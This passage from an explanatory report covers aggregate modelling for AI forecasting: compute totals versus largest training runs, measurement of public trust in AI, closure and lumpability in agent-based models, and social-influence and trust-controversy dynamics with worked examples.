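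### The largest training run and total inference

Compute also has to be divided by purpose. Training produces a model, and inference runs it. OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between inference and research and development (R&D). R&D had a larger share in 2024, when most R&D compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

A forecast of what the best AI system can do may need the size of the largest training run rather than total compute, because one large run can produce a more capable model than many small ones with the same total. The largest known run in Epoch AI's records is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, though developers have disclosed little about more recent models. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second at its peak. Working at a third of its peak, OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025 could have matched Grok 4's run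 in about five days. The largest run is therefore a small part of what a leading laboratory computes in a year, and total compute is a poor guide to its size. The rest of the fleet still matters, however, because it also runs experiments that improve the final model.

The compute available for economic use is closer to a sum. If a thousand firms want AI agents, their inference needs add up, and it makes no difference to them whether one data centre or fifty provide the total. Inference capacity may already be a constraint. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply.

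The growth rates show how much is at stake in the choice. The table converts published doubling times into annual factors.

| Quantity | Map | Growth per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest data centre, by power, since mid-2024 | maximum | 2.3× | Epoch AI |
| Chips sold each quarter, in H100e, since 2024 | sum | 2.5× | Epoch AI |
| All chips sold so far, in H100e, to mid-2026 | sum | 2.6× | Li |
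| Largest data centre, in H100e, since August 2024 | maximum | 3.3× | Epoch AI |
| All chips sold so far, in inference capacity, to mid-2026 | sum | 4.6× | Li |
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | close to a maximum | 5× | Epoch AI |

Over three years, growth of 2.3 times a year multiplies a quantity by 12, and growth of 5 times a year multiplies it by 125. If a simulated law takes effect when "compute" reaches a fixed level, the choice of series could move its start date by years. The rows cover different periods, which may explain some of the difference in growth rates.

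The leading laboratories' compute cannot grow faster than the world's total forever, so a model that extrapolates the two separately will eventually assign the laboratories more compute than exists. In one of Epoch AI's illustrations, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it each year while the world's total triples. Their share reaches about 40% after two and a half years and 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow only about as fast as the total.

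The two kinds of total also need different data. Epoch AI's survey of data centres covers an estimated 44% of global AI compute, and the dataset of Pilz and colleagues covers only 10–20% of AI supercomputer capacity. Either could correctly identify the largest site if it includes that site, but every missing site makes a sum too low.

### Whose trust, in whom, to do what

Trust has no standard unit comparable to the H100 for compute. A figure for trust has little meaning until the modeller specifies who trusts, which institution they trust and what they trust it to do. Lai and colleagues start from a definition of trust as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to another, in the expectation that the other will do something that matters to the first, even if the first cannot monitor or control it. In their model, the first party is the public, the second is AI systems that make public decisions,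 and the task is to make those decisions fairly, accountably and legitimately.

Their variable is a little narrower, measuring each person's perceived confidence in those systems. A person can be vulnerable to a welfare algorithm without having confidence in it, because they may still have to accept its decision. Lai and colleagues stress that their trust score does not measure whether the systems treat people fairly. A public that knows little about an unfair system may trust it highly.

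The three-laboratory example left these parts open. If T is trust in laboratories to prevent incidents, it makes sense for a regulator to act when T falls. If T is trust in the regulator, a fall might leave the regulator without the political support it needs to act, and the sign of the feedback could reverse.

Survey wording can have an equally large effect. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of September 2026, 39% of Americans thought AI was harming society, 55% thought a slowdown in its development would be good, and about three in four thought AI firms were not doing enough. A modeller who needs data might use any of these questions to measure trust, although none is about trust in a named institution. If T is the share of people who did not give the critical answer, it is 0.61 on the first question, 0.45 on the second and about 0.25 on the third. With the thresholds of 0.4 and 0.5 from the example,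 the regulator would leave the laboratories unrestricted on the first figure, keep the existing law on the second, and impose a restriction on the third.

Average trust also depends on which population is measured. Suppose that people under 40 have an average trust of 0.50 and older people 0.35. If people under 40 make up 40% of adults, average trust among adults is 0.41. If they make up 25% of voters, average trust among voters is 0.39, which is below the regulator's threshold. An elected government may care more about the average among voters, while a company that sells to the public may care more about the average among adults.

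Sampling error also makes it hard to measure changes over time, such as the three-point rise since August in the share of Americans who thought AI was harming society. With simple random samples of 1,000 people each month, the 95% margin of error on that change would be about four points, so there might have been no change. Reducing the margin to three points would take about 2,000 people in each poll. The simulated regulator responds to a difference between 0.399 and 0.401, so its data are far more precise than any real regulator's.

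### Why trust does not add up like compute

Trust can be a stock in Forrester's sense, but it does not follow the accounting rules that apply to chips or money. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100e, from xAI. The deal raises Anthropic's usable compute and lowers xAI's by the same amount, so the total does not change. A person who stops trusting OpenAI need not trust a regulator more, and may trust both less after the same scandal. People also keep their own trust when they persuade a friend to share it.

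Averages also combine differently from totals. Two countries with a million H100e each have two million together, but two equally large countries with average trust of 0.6 and 0.4 have a joint average of 0.5. The average can change without anyone changing their mind, because some people die and others reach voting age. An accounting check like the one in Bergmann's transaction routine therefore cannot detect a mistake in the trust equation.

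The numbers on the scale are partly arbitrary as well. Suppose a trust survey offers the answers "none", "a little", "some" and "a lot", scored 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. In one town everybody answers "some", for a mean of 0.67. In another, half answer "none" and half "a lot", for a mean of 0.5. If the analyst scores "some" as 0.4 instead, the second town ranks as more trusting. The share who answered "none" is 0% in the first town and 50% in the second under either scoring.

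### Two publics with the same average

A public in which everyone's trust is 0.5 has the same mean trust as one in which half the people are at 0.2 and half at 0.8. If people protest when their own trust is below 0.3, nobody in the first public protests, but half the people in the second do.

The first public can sometimes be the more volatile one. Suppose a scandal halves everyone's trust, which lowers the mean in both publics to 0.25. Everyone in the first public is now at 0.25 and protests. In the second, people are at 0.1 or 0.4, and the share of protesters stays at 50%. A model that tracks only mean trust would have to predict the same share of protesters in both publics before the scandal, and again after it.

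Adding a measure of spread to the mean is still not enough to determine how many people protest. The divided public has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. So does a third public with 18% of people at 0, 64% at 0.5 and 18% at 1, but only 18% of its people protest. For a rule with a threshold, the modeller needs the share of people below the threshold.

Equations for totals tend to lose information about individuals. Radosavljevic and colleagues warn that simplification can hide important dynamics when differences between individuals affect the outcome. Lai and colleagues avoid the problem by storing a separate trust value for every person.

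Mean trust is still the right measure for some actors. A regulator that reads only the average in a published poll responds to that average, however misleading it is, while protesters respond to their own trust. A model that includes both actors needs both the mean and the share of people with trust below 0.3. It can compute these from the number of people in each of ten bands of trust, from 0–0.1 up to 0.9–1, without a record for every citizen. These counts give the share exactly and the mean to within 0.05.

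## When totals are enough on their own

The number of people at each of ten levels of trust describes the public's trust at one moment, but it may not be enough to predict that trust a month later, which could also depend on who talks to whom. A macro variable has closure if it predicts its own future as well as full knowledge of the actors would. A forecaster can then replace thousands of simulated actors with one short equation. Without closure, the equation makes errors that are easy to mistake for random noise.

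### Two routes to the next total

A modeller can compute next quarter's total compute in two ways: step every laboratory forward and then add up, or add up first and then apply an equation to the total. The total has closure if both routes always lead to the same answer. Atay, Banisch and colleagues (2018), in *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics*, write this condition as

πφ = ψπ

Here φ moves the full record of the actors forward by one step, π is the aggregation map, and ψ is the equation that moves the total forward by one step. Each side is applied from right to left, so πφ means "step, then aggregate" and ψπ means "aggregate, then step". The same ψ must work for every state of the actors the modeller cares about.

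In Run A, the laboratories hold 50, 30 and 20 units and all grow by 20%. Growing each laboratory and then adding gives 60 + 36 + 24 = 120, and growing the total directly gives 100 × 1.2 = 120. The same ψ also works for Run B's 80, 10 and 10 units. But if the three laboratories grow by 10%, 20% and 30% instead, Run A's total becomes 55 + 36 + 26 = 117 and Run B's becomes 88 + 12 + 13 = 113, and an equation whose only input is the starting total of 100 cannot produce both.

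Atay and colleagues measure the size of such a failure by

δ = sup ‖π(φ(x)) − ψ(π(x))‖

The bars mean the size of the gap between the two routes, and "sup" means the largest gap over all the states x under study. If those states are just the two industries above, the best equation turns 100 into 115, and δ is 2 units. δ measures the gap after a single step, so a small δ does not guarantee a good forecast many steps ahead.

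For models with a random element, there is also a definition in terms of information:

I(Y_next; X_now | Y_now) = 0

The left side measures how much full knowledge of the actors reduces uncertainty about the next total once the present total is known. If it is zero, the macro variable has informational closure. Suppose a forecaster sees a total of 100 and thinks Run A and Run B equally likely. The next total is then equally likely to be 117 or 113, and the laboratories' records would settle which, so they provide one bit of information. If the forecaster is already 99% sure of Run A, the records provide only 0.08 bits on average, although δ is still 2. A modeller who worries about rare disasters should therefore look at δ as well.

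Atay and colleagues prove that the information a total's past adds to its present value can never exceed this quantity. An informationally closed total therefore has no memory, meaning that its history does not help to predict it once the present value is known. But a total can have no memory without being informationally closed. Suppose laboratories toss a coin each quarter to decide what they will buy in the next one, and keep the result secret. The history of total purchases then does not help to predict them, but anyone who could read the plans would predict them perfectly. So finding no memory in a published series does not show that the actors are irrelevant.

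### Counting opinions in the voter model

Many agent-based models are Markov chains, in which the probabilities of the actors' next configuration depend only on the current one. *The Probabilistic Structure of Discrete Agent-Based Models* (2014) shows how to derive these probabilities from the actors' rules. The chains are hard to work with because they have so many configurations. A hundred actors with two possible opinions each have 2¹⁰⁰ configurations, or about 10³⁰.

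A modeller can shrink the chain by sorting configurations into groups. By the lumpability theorem, the groups form a Markov chain of their own, from any starting point, if and only if all configurations in the same group have the same probability of moving to any given group. Atay and colleagues illustrate this with a textbook example of a country whose weather is sunny, rainy or snowy. The next day is sunny with probability 1/4 after either rain or snow, so rain and snow can form a single group, "bad weather". Sun and rain cannot form a group, because the probability of snow is 1/2 after sun but 1/4 after rain.

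The voter model is a standard test case for this theorem. Each actor's opinion is either "yes" or "no". At every step, the computer picks two actors at random and one copies the other's opinion, until everyone agrees. The obvious macro variable is the number of actors who say yes.

If everyone mixes evenly, this count has closure. With b yes-actors among N, the count rises by one with probability b(N − b)/N² and falls by one with the same probability, whichever actors say yes. Banisch and Lima (2012), in *Markov Chain Aggregation for Simple Agent-Based Models on Symmetric Networks*, show that removing one link can break closure. They start with three actors and cut the link between actors 2 and 3, who can then copy only actor 1. If only actor 1 says yes, the count falls to zero at the next step with probability 1/2. If only actor 2 or only actor 3 says yes, the probability is 1/4. Because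 these probabilities differ even though the count is 1 in both cases, the count no longer meets the condition of the theorem.

Banisch and Lima also simulate two villages of 50 people each, where a link between villages is a hundredth as strong as a link within one. The table compares three situations in which 50 of the 100 people say yes. The middle column follows from the link strengths, and the last column gives Banisch and Lima's results.

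| Where the 50 yes-actors are | Chance that the count changes at the next step | Average number of steps to consensus |
|---|---|---|
| One population that mixes evenly | 50% | 6,880 |
| Two villages, 25 in each | 51% | 9,437 |
| Two villages, all 50 in the same one | 1% | 11,921 |

When each village is unanimous, people nearly always talk to someone who already agrees with them, so the count hardly changes. A poll of the whole population would give 50% in every row.

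Recording the two villages' counts separately restores closure exactly, because people within a village are interchangeable. This takes 51 × 51 = 2,601 groups, which a computer can handle easily. Less tidy networks can't be simplified nearly as much. For 100 people in a ring who copy only their immediate neighbours, Banisch and Lima's method still leaves more than 10²⁸ groups.

Banisch, Lima and Araújo (2012) conclude in *Aggregation and Emergence in Agent-Based Models* that a Markov description at the macro level is impossible without any symmetry among the actors. This is slightly too strong, because the two opinions in the voter model play identical roles. Whatever the network, a modeller can always merge each configuration with the one in which every actor holds the opposite opinion. But that only halves the number of configurations, so their conclusion holds for practical purposes. Real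 social networks have few exact symmetries, and a modeller who represents public opinion by one number should expect an approximation.

### Memory and noise in the total

When closure fails, the total's past values help predict its future. Suppose a forecaster of the two villages sees the count stay at 50 for ten steps. If 25 people in each village say yes, the chance of this is less than one in a thousand. If each village is unanimous, it is about 90%. The forecaster can therefore be almost certain how the opinions are distributed, and should expect the count to stay at 50 for longer. The total has memory even though the individual actors have none, because its past values contain clues about what the current total leaves out.

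The other symptom is added randomness. In the example with unequal growth rates, nothing about the laboratories is random, but a forecaster who sees only the total of 100 finds it followed sometimes by 117 and sometimes by 113. A statistical model would treat the difference as noise. Atay and colleagues point out that aggregation can also remove randomness, because independent shocks to many actors average out.

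However, a large number of actors does not guarantee closure. Many models of brain tissue calculate how often a population of neurons fires from the population's average voltage. The correct figure is the average of the individual neurons' firing rates. Because the relationship between voltage and firing rate is nonlinear, the two figures generally differ unless all the neurons have the same voltage. Atay and colleagues note that the discrepancy remains even for infinitely many neurons. A modeller who calculates the number of protesters from the public's average trust makes the same error.

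When a total is not enough on its own, modellers can use finer groups, such as separate counts for each village, or add a macro variable that measures what the total leaves out. The added variable must also be predictable. In the voter model, if all links are equally strong, the number of linked pairs who disagree gives the exact chance that the number of people holding each opinion will change at the next step. On most networks, though, the number of disagreeing pairs does not determine its own next value, so a model that adds it is accurate for one step and then becomes less accurate.

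The third remedy is to add past values of the total, called lags, as inputs. This is often the only choice when only the total has been recorded. Banisch (2014), in *From Microscopic Heterogeneity to Macroscopic Complexity in the Contrarian Voter Model*, measured how much lags help in the two villages, using a variant in which people occasionally adopt the opposite of what they hear. The two readings before the present one added almost equal amounts of information, so the value of older readings did not fade quickly. Banisch, Lima and Araújo warn that the memory can be infinite, in which case a finite number of lags is only an approximation.

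The count's memory also depended on how often people were contrary. If they are contrary half the time, every new opinion is a coin toss, so the network has no effect and the count has exact closure. With links between villages a hundredth as strong as those within them, the count had the most memory when people were contrary about 5% of the time. So a modeller who checks closure at one setting can't assume that it holds at another, even on the same network.

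### Risk-weighted compute in the three-laboratory model

As long as the regulator doesn't restrict the laboratories, a forecaster can predict total compute from its current value alone, because it grows by 20% a quarter. But restrictions depend on trust, so the forecaster has to predict compute and trust together. With 100 units of compute and trust of 0.6, trust in the next quarter could be anywhere from 0.30, if the riskiest laboratory holds all the compute, to 0.55, if the safest one does. The best single guess is 0.425, so δ is 0.125, which is more than the gap between the regulator's thresholds of 0.4 and 0.5.

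A different total works much better. Risk-weighted compute is the sum in the formula for the incident load, before the division by 100:

W = 0.05c₁ + 0.10c₂ + 0.30c₃

W is 11.5 in Run A and 8.0 in Run B. Without a restriction, all holdings grow by 20%, so W does too. Under a restriction, compute doesn't grow, so W stays constant and the load is a tenth of W/100. The next values of W, trust and the law therefore depend only on their present values, so the three have exact closure. An industry with only the second laboratory, holding 115 units, would also have a W of 11.5. Its restrictions would always start and end in the same quarters as Run A's, although it has 15% more compute than Run A.

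The result depends on the laboratories growing at the same rate. If the third laboratory grew by 40% a quarter and the others by 20%, W would rise from 11.5 to 15.0 in Run A, while in the industry with only the second laboratory it would still rise to 13.8.

Equal growth rates can also make total compute look like a better predictor than it is, because they keep each laboratory's share constant. In Run A, the load without restrictions is therefore always 0.00115 times total compute. A forecaster who had seen only Run A could fit an equation to the total and predict the load perfectly until a merger or a change in growth rates altered the shares. The related concept of weak lumpability covers groups that form a Markov chain only from particular starting distributions. Banisch shows that the total count in the two villages fails even this weaker condition. AI forecasters have only one history,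 in which the same few laboratories have held most of the compute that matters, so a good fit to past totals is weak evidence of closure.

Even with equal growth rates, W can fail when the law changes. Suppose the restriction applies only to laboratories with more than 30 units. Run F starts with 70, 5 and 25 units, which gives the same total and the same W as Run A.

| | Run A | Run F |
|---|---|---|
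| Holdings in quarter 2 | 72, 43.2, 28.8 | 100.8, 7.2, 36 |
| Total compute | 144 | 144 |
| Risk-weighted compute, W | 16.56 | 16.56 |
| Trust in quarter 2 | 0.370 | 0.370 |
| Load under the size-based restriction | 0.0943 | 0.0230 |
| Trust in quarter 3 | 0.322 | 0.393 |

The two industries have the same total compute, W, trust and law in force. But the restriction covers the riskiest laboratory in Run F, while in Run A that laboratory is just small enough to escape it. Splitting W into the parts held by large and small laboratories would give the right load for quarter 2. It would not show that Run A's third laboratory is about to grow past 30 units and come under the restriction in quarter 3. With only three laboratories, it is simplest to keep all three records.

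An aggregate can therefore be sufficient in one regime and fail in the next. Data from before the size-based restriction can't reveal this problem, because W predicts everything perfectly until the restriction begins. The Lucas critique in economics is the related point that relationships fitted under one policy may not hold under another. Thresholds in AI regulation often depend on the size of a model or company, so this kind of failure is a practical concern.

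### Krusell and Smith's approximate aggregation

Economics provides the strongest case for using few totals. *Income and Wealth Heterogeneity in the Macroeconomy* (Krusell and Smith, 1998) models an economy with infinitely many households. The households start out alike, but their luck at work differs and they cannot insure themselves against bad luck. Economy-wide productivity also rises and falls. Households save in a single asset and can borrow only up to a limit, so they end up with very different amounts of wealth.

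To decide how much to save, a household has to predict future wages and interest rates. These depend on the total capital in the economy, and therefore on the saving of every other household. In principle, each household would have to keep track of the entire distribution of wealth. Krusell and Smith let households use only its mean:

log(mean capital next period) = A + B × log(mean capital now)

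A and B take one pair of values when productivity is high and another when it is low. The modeller guesses these values, works out how households would save if they relied on the resulting forecasts, and simulates a large population. The modeller then fits the equation to the simulated capital to get new values of A and B, and repeats the procedure until the values stop changing. The final equation fits the simulation almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of variation it explains) above 0.9999, according to *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026). Krusell and Smith called this result approximate aggregation.

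It works for much the same reason as risk-weighted compute. In this model, households save nearly the same fraction of any additional wealth, so moving a thousand dollars from one household to another leaves total saving almost unchanged, and the distribution of wealth hardly matters. Households close to the borrowing limit behave differently, but they own too little capital to affect the total much.

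Both parts of that explanation can fail. *When Inequality Matters for Macro and Macro Matters for Inequality* (Ahn, Kaplan and colleagues, 2018) gives households a second asset, which pays more but is costly to sell. Some households put all their wealth into this asset and spend whatever they earn, as if they were poor, and there are enough of them to affect the total. When Ahn and colleagues matched the model to data on household income, wealth and spending, approximate aggregation failed. After a productivity shock, total consumption responded more strongly, and for a shorter time, than in a model with one asset or a single typical household. The two-asset model also came closer than the single-household models to matching how real consumption varies much less than income and responds to predictable changes in income. This is good evidence that the 1998 result depends on its assumptions,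 but it does not test how well either kind of model forecasts.

The measure of success, R², can also be very high for an equation that is clearly inaccurate. Den Haan (2010), in *Assessing the accuracy of the aggregate law of motion*, constructed such equations using data from a Krusell-Smith economy. With an R² of 0.9999, the true standard deviation of capital could be up to 14% higher than the equation implied, and with 0.99 it could be up to 119% higher. R² is too lenient because it tests one step at a time and resets the equation to the true total before each step. If an equation for compute predicted 1% too little growth every quarter, each one-quarter forecast would look excellent, but after ten years of running by itself the equation would be a third too low. Den Haan therefore recommends testing the equation without correcting it from the simulated individuals at any step. The same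 test would suit a model of AI laboratories.

Other researchers disagree about how far the result extends. *The Time-Interlaced Self-Consistent Master System of Heterogeneous-Agent Models* (2023) solves the original economy by another method and finds Krusell and Smith's equation remarkably accurate, but says there is no reason to expect the same accuracy in other cases. *Structural Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Agent Macroeconomics* (2025) reports that the distribution has a non-trivial effect on the total even in this simple economy. That need not contradict the high R², which measures the equation's average fit across the economy's usual states. The distribution could still matter a great deal after unusual events, which are often what interest AI forecasters most.

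Approximate aggregation is also much less likely to hold for AI laboratories than for these households, because a laboratory that runs short of cash may own a large share of the total.

### Whether closure settles which level to model

One could argue from this that forecasters never need a coupled model. If a total has closure, they can predict it from its own past values without simulating the actors. If it doesn't, an equation for the total is wrong and only the actors are worth simulating.

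Closure concerns only the future of the macro variables in question, so it is not enough to justify dropping the actors. In the three-laboratory model, W, trust and the law predict every restriction, but not which laboratory has the most compute. Questions about distribution need information that a total omits. Ahn and colleagues simulate a fall in the productivity of unskilled workers, which causes a recession that hurts those workers most and increases inequality. A policymaker who saw only average consumption would miss these unequal effects. Questions about new policies can also require information about the actors, because a rule that exempts small laboratories can destroy the closure that held without it. A modeller usually needs the actors' rules, or detailed data about the actors, even to find out whether a total has closure.

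A total without exact closure can still be useful if it is approximately closed. How much error is tolerable depends on the decision that the forecast is for. In Run A, trust is 0.497 in quarter 11 and the regulator lifts the restriction a quarter later, so an error of 0.005 could put the lifting in the wrong quarter. The same error wouldn't matter to someone who wanted to know whether trust will recover to its starting level of 0.6 by then.

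A total can be enough to answer some questions exactly, even without closure. In the two villages, each person in a pair is equally likely to copy the other, so the count is as likely to rise as to fall at every step. The chance that everyone ends up saying yes therefore equals the share who say yes now, wherever they live. The count gives little information, however, about how long the villages will take to agree.

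Ahn and colleagues found that the mean was not enough, but they still avoided tracking every household. Their method uses a computer to work out which features of the distribution matter for predicting prices, and keeps only those. It assumes that shocks to the whole economy are small, and becomes less accurate as they grow. If an AI model includes sudden changes in law or technology, the modeller would have to check this kind of reduced description against the full set of actors.

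Even a crude total sometimes gives a useful range. In the three-laboratory model, 100 units of compute and trust of 0.6 lead to a restriction in quarter 1 if the riskiest laboratory holds all the compute, and in quarter 4 if the safest one does. Every other division of the compute gives a date within that range. A company that only needs to know whether to expect a restriction by quarter 4 can therefore use the total alone, but a legislature that wants to know what an exemption for small laboratories would do needs to know how much each laboratory holds.

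## How totals act back on actors

To build a coupled model, the modeller has to choose which totals to track and specify how they affect each actor's next decision. The rule f_i represents this effect, but the notation does not show how the totals reach a laboratory or a citizen. The four common channels are hard constraints, prices, information and social influence.

### Four channels

A hard constraint stops actors from doing what they planned. In Run A, the laboratories want to add 10, 6 and 4 units of compute in the first quarter. Suppose chip makers can deliver only 12 of these 20 units. If they fill 60% of every order, the laboratories receive 6, 3.6 and 2.4 units, and the next incident load is 0.129. If they serve the largest customer first, the laboratories receive 10, 2 and 0, and the load is 0.122. A model therefore needs a rationing rule as well as a limit. This channel works even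 if the laboratories do not know the total, because the chip makers enforce the limit.

Total spending affects every buyer through the price. Suppose 4,000 chips are for sale and the three laboratories have $50 million, $30 million and $20 million to spend. If the price rises until the chips just sell out, it reaches $25,000, and the second laboratory gets 1,200 chips. If the largest laboratory doubles its budget, the price reaches $37,500 and the second laboratory gets only 800, although its own budget and plans are the same. The second laboratory needs to know only the price to work out how many chips it can buy. A laboratory with a fixed-price contract is not affected until the contract ends.

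Information changes what actors expect. CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026) reported that the Nasdaq share index fell by 147 points on a Monday in September 2026, after AI executives called for slower development. The Express Tribune's *AI risk warnings rattle global markets* (2026) reported that the Nasdaq 100, a narrower index, was down 1.2% in early trading, at a six-week low. A call for a slowdown does not itself remove any chips or data centres, so investors were presumably revising their expectations for the industry.

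Social influence works through people's wish to do as others do. A citizen might support a pause in AI development because most of her friends do. She sees the views of her own circle rather than the national total, so national opinion influences her through a small and possibly unrepresentative sample.

| Channel | AI example | Who enforces or perceives the total | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | Chip makers cannot fill every order, or the grid cannot supply a new data centre | Chip makers and grid operators enforce it | None for the refusal, but often years to add capacity |
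| Price | One laboratory's orders make chips dearer for its rivals | Sellers set the price and buyers see it | Until the next purchase or contract |
| Information | Investors sell shares after a warning about the industry | Anyone who reads the news or a published figure | Hours for traders, often months for legislatures |
| Social influence | A citizen adopts her friends' view of a pause | Each person perceives their own circle | One conversation for a friend, many for a whole public |

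A single event can act through several channels. New limits on chip exports would constrain the laboratories they cover, change the price for the others, and give investors new information. But a modeller should not count the same scarcity twice. If the price of chips already rises until orders match supply, a separate cap on orders is redundant.

### How the same people can form two publics

The standard model of social influence comes from the economists Brock and Durlauf (2001), in *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions I*. Each person makes a choice ω, which could be +1 for supporting a pause in AI development and −1 for opposing it. The payoff from a choice has three parts:

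payoff(ω) = hω + Jωm + ε(ω)

h is the private advantage of supporting the pause, which is the same for everyone. m is the average choice people expect from the public, from −1 to +1, and J is how strongly they want to conform to it. The last term, ε(ω), is a random personal taste that others cannot see.

A person supports the pause if that gives the higher payoff, which happens when ε(−1) − ε(+1) is less than 2(h + Jm). Brock and Durlauf assume that this difference in tastes follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve much like the normal distribution. The probability of support is then

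P = 1 / (1 + e^(−2β(h + Jm)))

A larger β means that personal tastes vary less, so people respond more strongly to h and m. The average choice is the probability of support minus the probability of opposition, or 2P − 1. This simplifies to tanh(β(h + Jm)), where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to +1. If the public is large and people's expectations are correct, the average choice must equal the m that people expected:

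m = tanh(β(h + Jm))

The equation is self-consistent, meaning that its solutions are the expectations that come true when everybody holds them. Suppose that people have no private leaning (h = 0) and that βJ = 1.5. The equation then has three solutions, m = 0 and m ≈ ±0.859, which correspond to 50%, 93% and 7% support.

If people expect this month's average to equal last month's, a small deviation from a solution is multiplied each month by the slope of the curve at that solution, βJ(1 − m²). At m = 0 the slope is 1.5, so deviations grow and the solution is unstable. At m = ±0.859 it is about 0.39, so deviations shrink and both solutions are stable. A public that starts at 51% support reaches 85% after ten months and settles at 93%, while one that starts at 49% falls to 15% in the same time and settles at 7%. This can happen even when the people in both publics have identical preferences.

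With no private leaning (h = 0), multiple solutions exist only if βJ is greater than 1. When there is a private leaning, the public can settle far from it. Suppose 59% of people would support the pause if they acted on private reasons alone. With βJ = 1.5, support can still hold steady at 15%, because people see how few others support the pause. If private reasons alone would produce 61% support, the low solution no longer exists, and support climbs to 96%. A poll is therefore a poor measure of people's private leanings if the wish to conform is strong.

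*Integrating economic and psychological insights in binary choice models with social interactions* notes that distributions of tastes other than the logistic also produce multiple solutions. The assumption that everyone wants to conform, and to the same average, is more restrictive. Volpe (2026), in *Discrete Choice with Generalized Social Interactions*, divides people into types and lets each type conform to some types and distinguish itself from others. If two types each want to differ from the other, a campaign that raises support in one can lower it in the other. Supporters of rival political parties might respond to a proposed pause in this way.

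A strong wish to differ from one's own type can also leave a public with no stable outcome. Suppose research teams choose between two approaches to AI and prefer the less crowded one, with h = 0 and βJ = −1.5. The only solution is an even split, where the slope is −1.5. If one approach is slightly ahead and all the teams reconsider at once, they overshoot in the other direction, and eventually each approach's share alternates between 93% and 7%. If fewer than 80% of the teams reconsider in each round, the even split is stable, so the order in which a program updates its actors can decide the result.

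Evidence for this kind of social influence comes from outside AI. Volpe analysed data from primary schools in Tennessee and from a deworming programme in Kenya, and found that pupils conformed more to similar peers. Classmates may also behave alike because they share circumstances, such as a good teacher, so Volpe compares different types of pupil in the same classroom. If the shared circumstances are unobserved, this method can show that girls influence other girls more than they influence boys, but not how strong either influence is. Estimates of J for opinions about AI would have the same problem, because friends who distrust a laboratory may simply have read the same article.

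### A model of trust and controversy

In Brock and Durlauf's model, only people's choices feed back on themselves. Lai and colleagues include a second feedback, the one among controversies that the three-laboratory model left out. If everyone in the public is alike, their trust equation has the same form as in that model:

T(next) = aT + (1 − a)T₁ + bS

T is current trust on a scale from 0 to 2, T₁ is the inherent trust people tend to return to, and S is the intensity of controversy they perceive. The weight a measures how strongly people follow the current trust of those around them. Because b is negative, controversy reduces trust. In the full model, a and b differ from person to person, and a network determines who influences whom.

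Controversy has a baseline, μ, and a memory, H:

S = μ + H

H(next) = γH + αT + βS

At each step, a share γ of the memory survives, and current controversy adds to it with strength β and trust with strength α. Lai and colleagues call β self-excitation, and it is unrelated to the β in Brock and Durlauf's model. If we replace S with μ + H, a unit of memory becomes γ + β units one step later. Perhaps half of that comes from people remembering old scandals and half from each scandal prompting new ones.

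The next step is to ask what happens to a small disturbance. The Jacobian is a table of how much each variable's next value changes when a current value rises by one unit. With a public of identical people, it has four entries:

| | T rises by one now | H rises by one now |
|---|---|---|
| Change in next T | a | b |
| Change in next H | α | γ + β |

Some combinations of disturbances to T and H keep their proportions and are multiplied by a fixed factor at each step. These factors are the eigenvalues of the Jacobian, and its spectral radius, ρ, is the largest absolute value among them. Every disturbance eventually dies out if ρ is below one, while almost any disturbance grows if ρ is above one. The slopes of 1.5 and 0.39 in Brock and Durlauf's model are the same measure for a system with a single variable.

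Lai and colleagues simulated five people for 50 steps with baseline values of α = 0.005, β = 0.4 and γ = 0.5. They drew each a at random between 0.4 and 0.9 and each b between −0.05 and −0.01. Trust overshot briefly, then settled at the level calculated from the equations. For identical people with mid-range values, a = 0.65 and b = −0.03, the eigenvalues are 0.899 and 0.651, so the slower-decaying disturbance halves about every six or seven steps.

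They then raised α to 0.05 and varied one parameter at a time. With memory γ at 0.5, the system became unstable when self-excitation β passed about 0.50. With β at 0.3, it became unstable when γ passed about 0.70. Both boundaries are where γ + β reaches about one, so that each controversy leaves behind at least as much controversy as there was before.

That boundary has little to do with trust, because controversy grows by itself and trust falls as a consequence. When Lai and colleagues raised α from zero to 0.5, a hundred times its baseline, ρ never exceeded 0.9. With the mid-range values above, α would have to reach about 14 before the loop between trust and controversy made the system unstable. The experiments therefore show how self-exciting controversy can lower trust, but provide little evidence about the two-way loop that motivates the model.

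The network can also have little effect on when the system becomes unstable. Lai and colleagues compared ten people in a random network, in two echo chambers, and in a star with one influential person at the centre. The echo chambers kept the two groups' average trust about 0.11 apart, compared with 0.01 in the random network, but all three systems became unstable at nearly the same parameter values. Lai and colleagues prove that these values must be close when γ + β is sufficiently larger than everyone's a, but otherwise the network can matter a great deal.

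### Why high trust can be fragile

Inherent trust, T₁, and baseline controversy, μ, help determine where trust settles. Neither appears in the Jacobian, so neither affects whether trust returns after a disturbance. The table compares two publics with the same memory (0.5), a, b, α and μ, but different inherent trust and self-excitation.

| | High-trust public | Low-trust public |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent trust, T₁ | 1.8 | 0.4 |
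| Self-excitation, β | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| Trust at rest | 1.32 | 0.39 |
| Spectral radius, ρ | 0.990 | 0.697 |
| Steps for the slowest disturbance to halve | 66 | 2 |

If a new social media platform raised self-excitation by 0.05 in both publics, the high-trust public would become unstable and the low-trust public would hardly change. A scandal alone could not make either unstable, because it changes the current values of trust and controversy but not the parameters. A regulator that watches only the level of trust would wrongly expect the low-trust public to become unstable.

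Stability also doesn't show that an AI system deserves trust. Lai and colleagues point out that trust may recover because somebody repaired the harm or because people gave up complaining.

The model has serious limits, most of which Lai and colleagues acknowledge. It is linear, so in the unstable range trust keeps falling without limit and soon drops below its scale of 0 to 2. Real trust would presumably level off or settle at a new low. The model is also deterministic and tracks average controversy, whereas a real public experiences separate scandals, whose timing matters most near the boundary. Nobody has yet fitted the parameters to data, so the boundaries of 0.50 and 0.70 come from the equations and are not estimates for any country.

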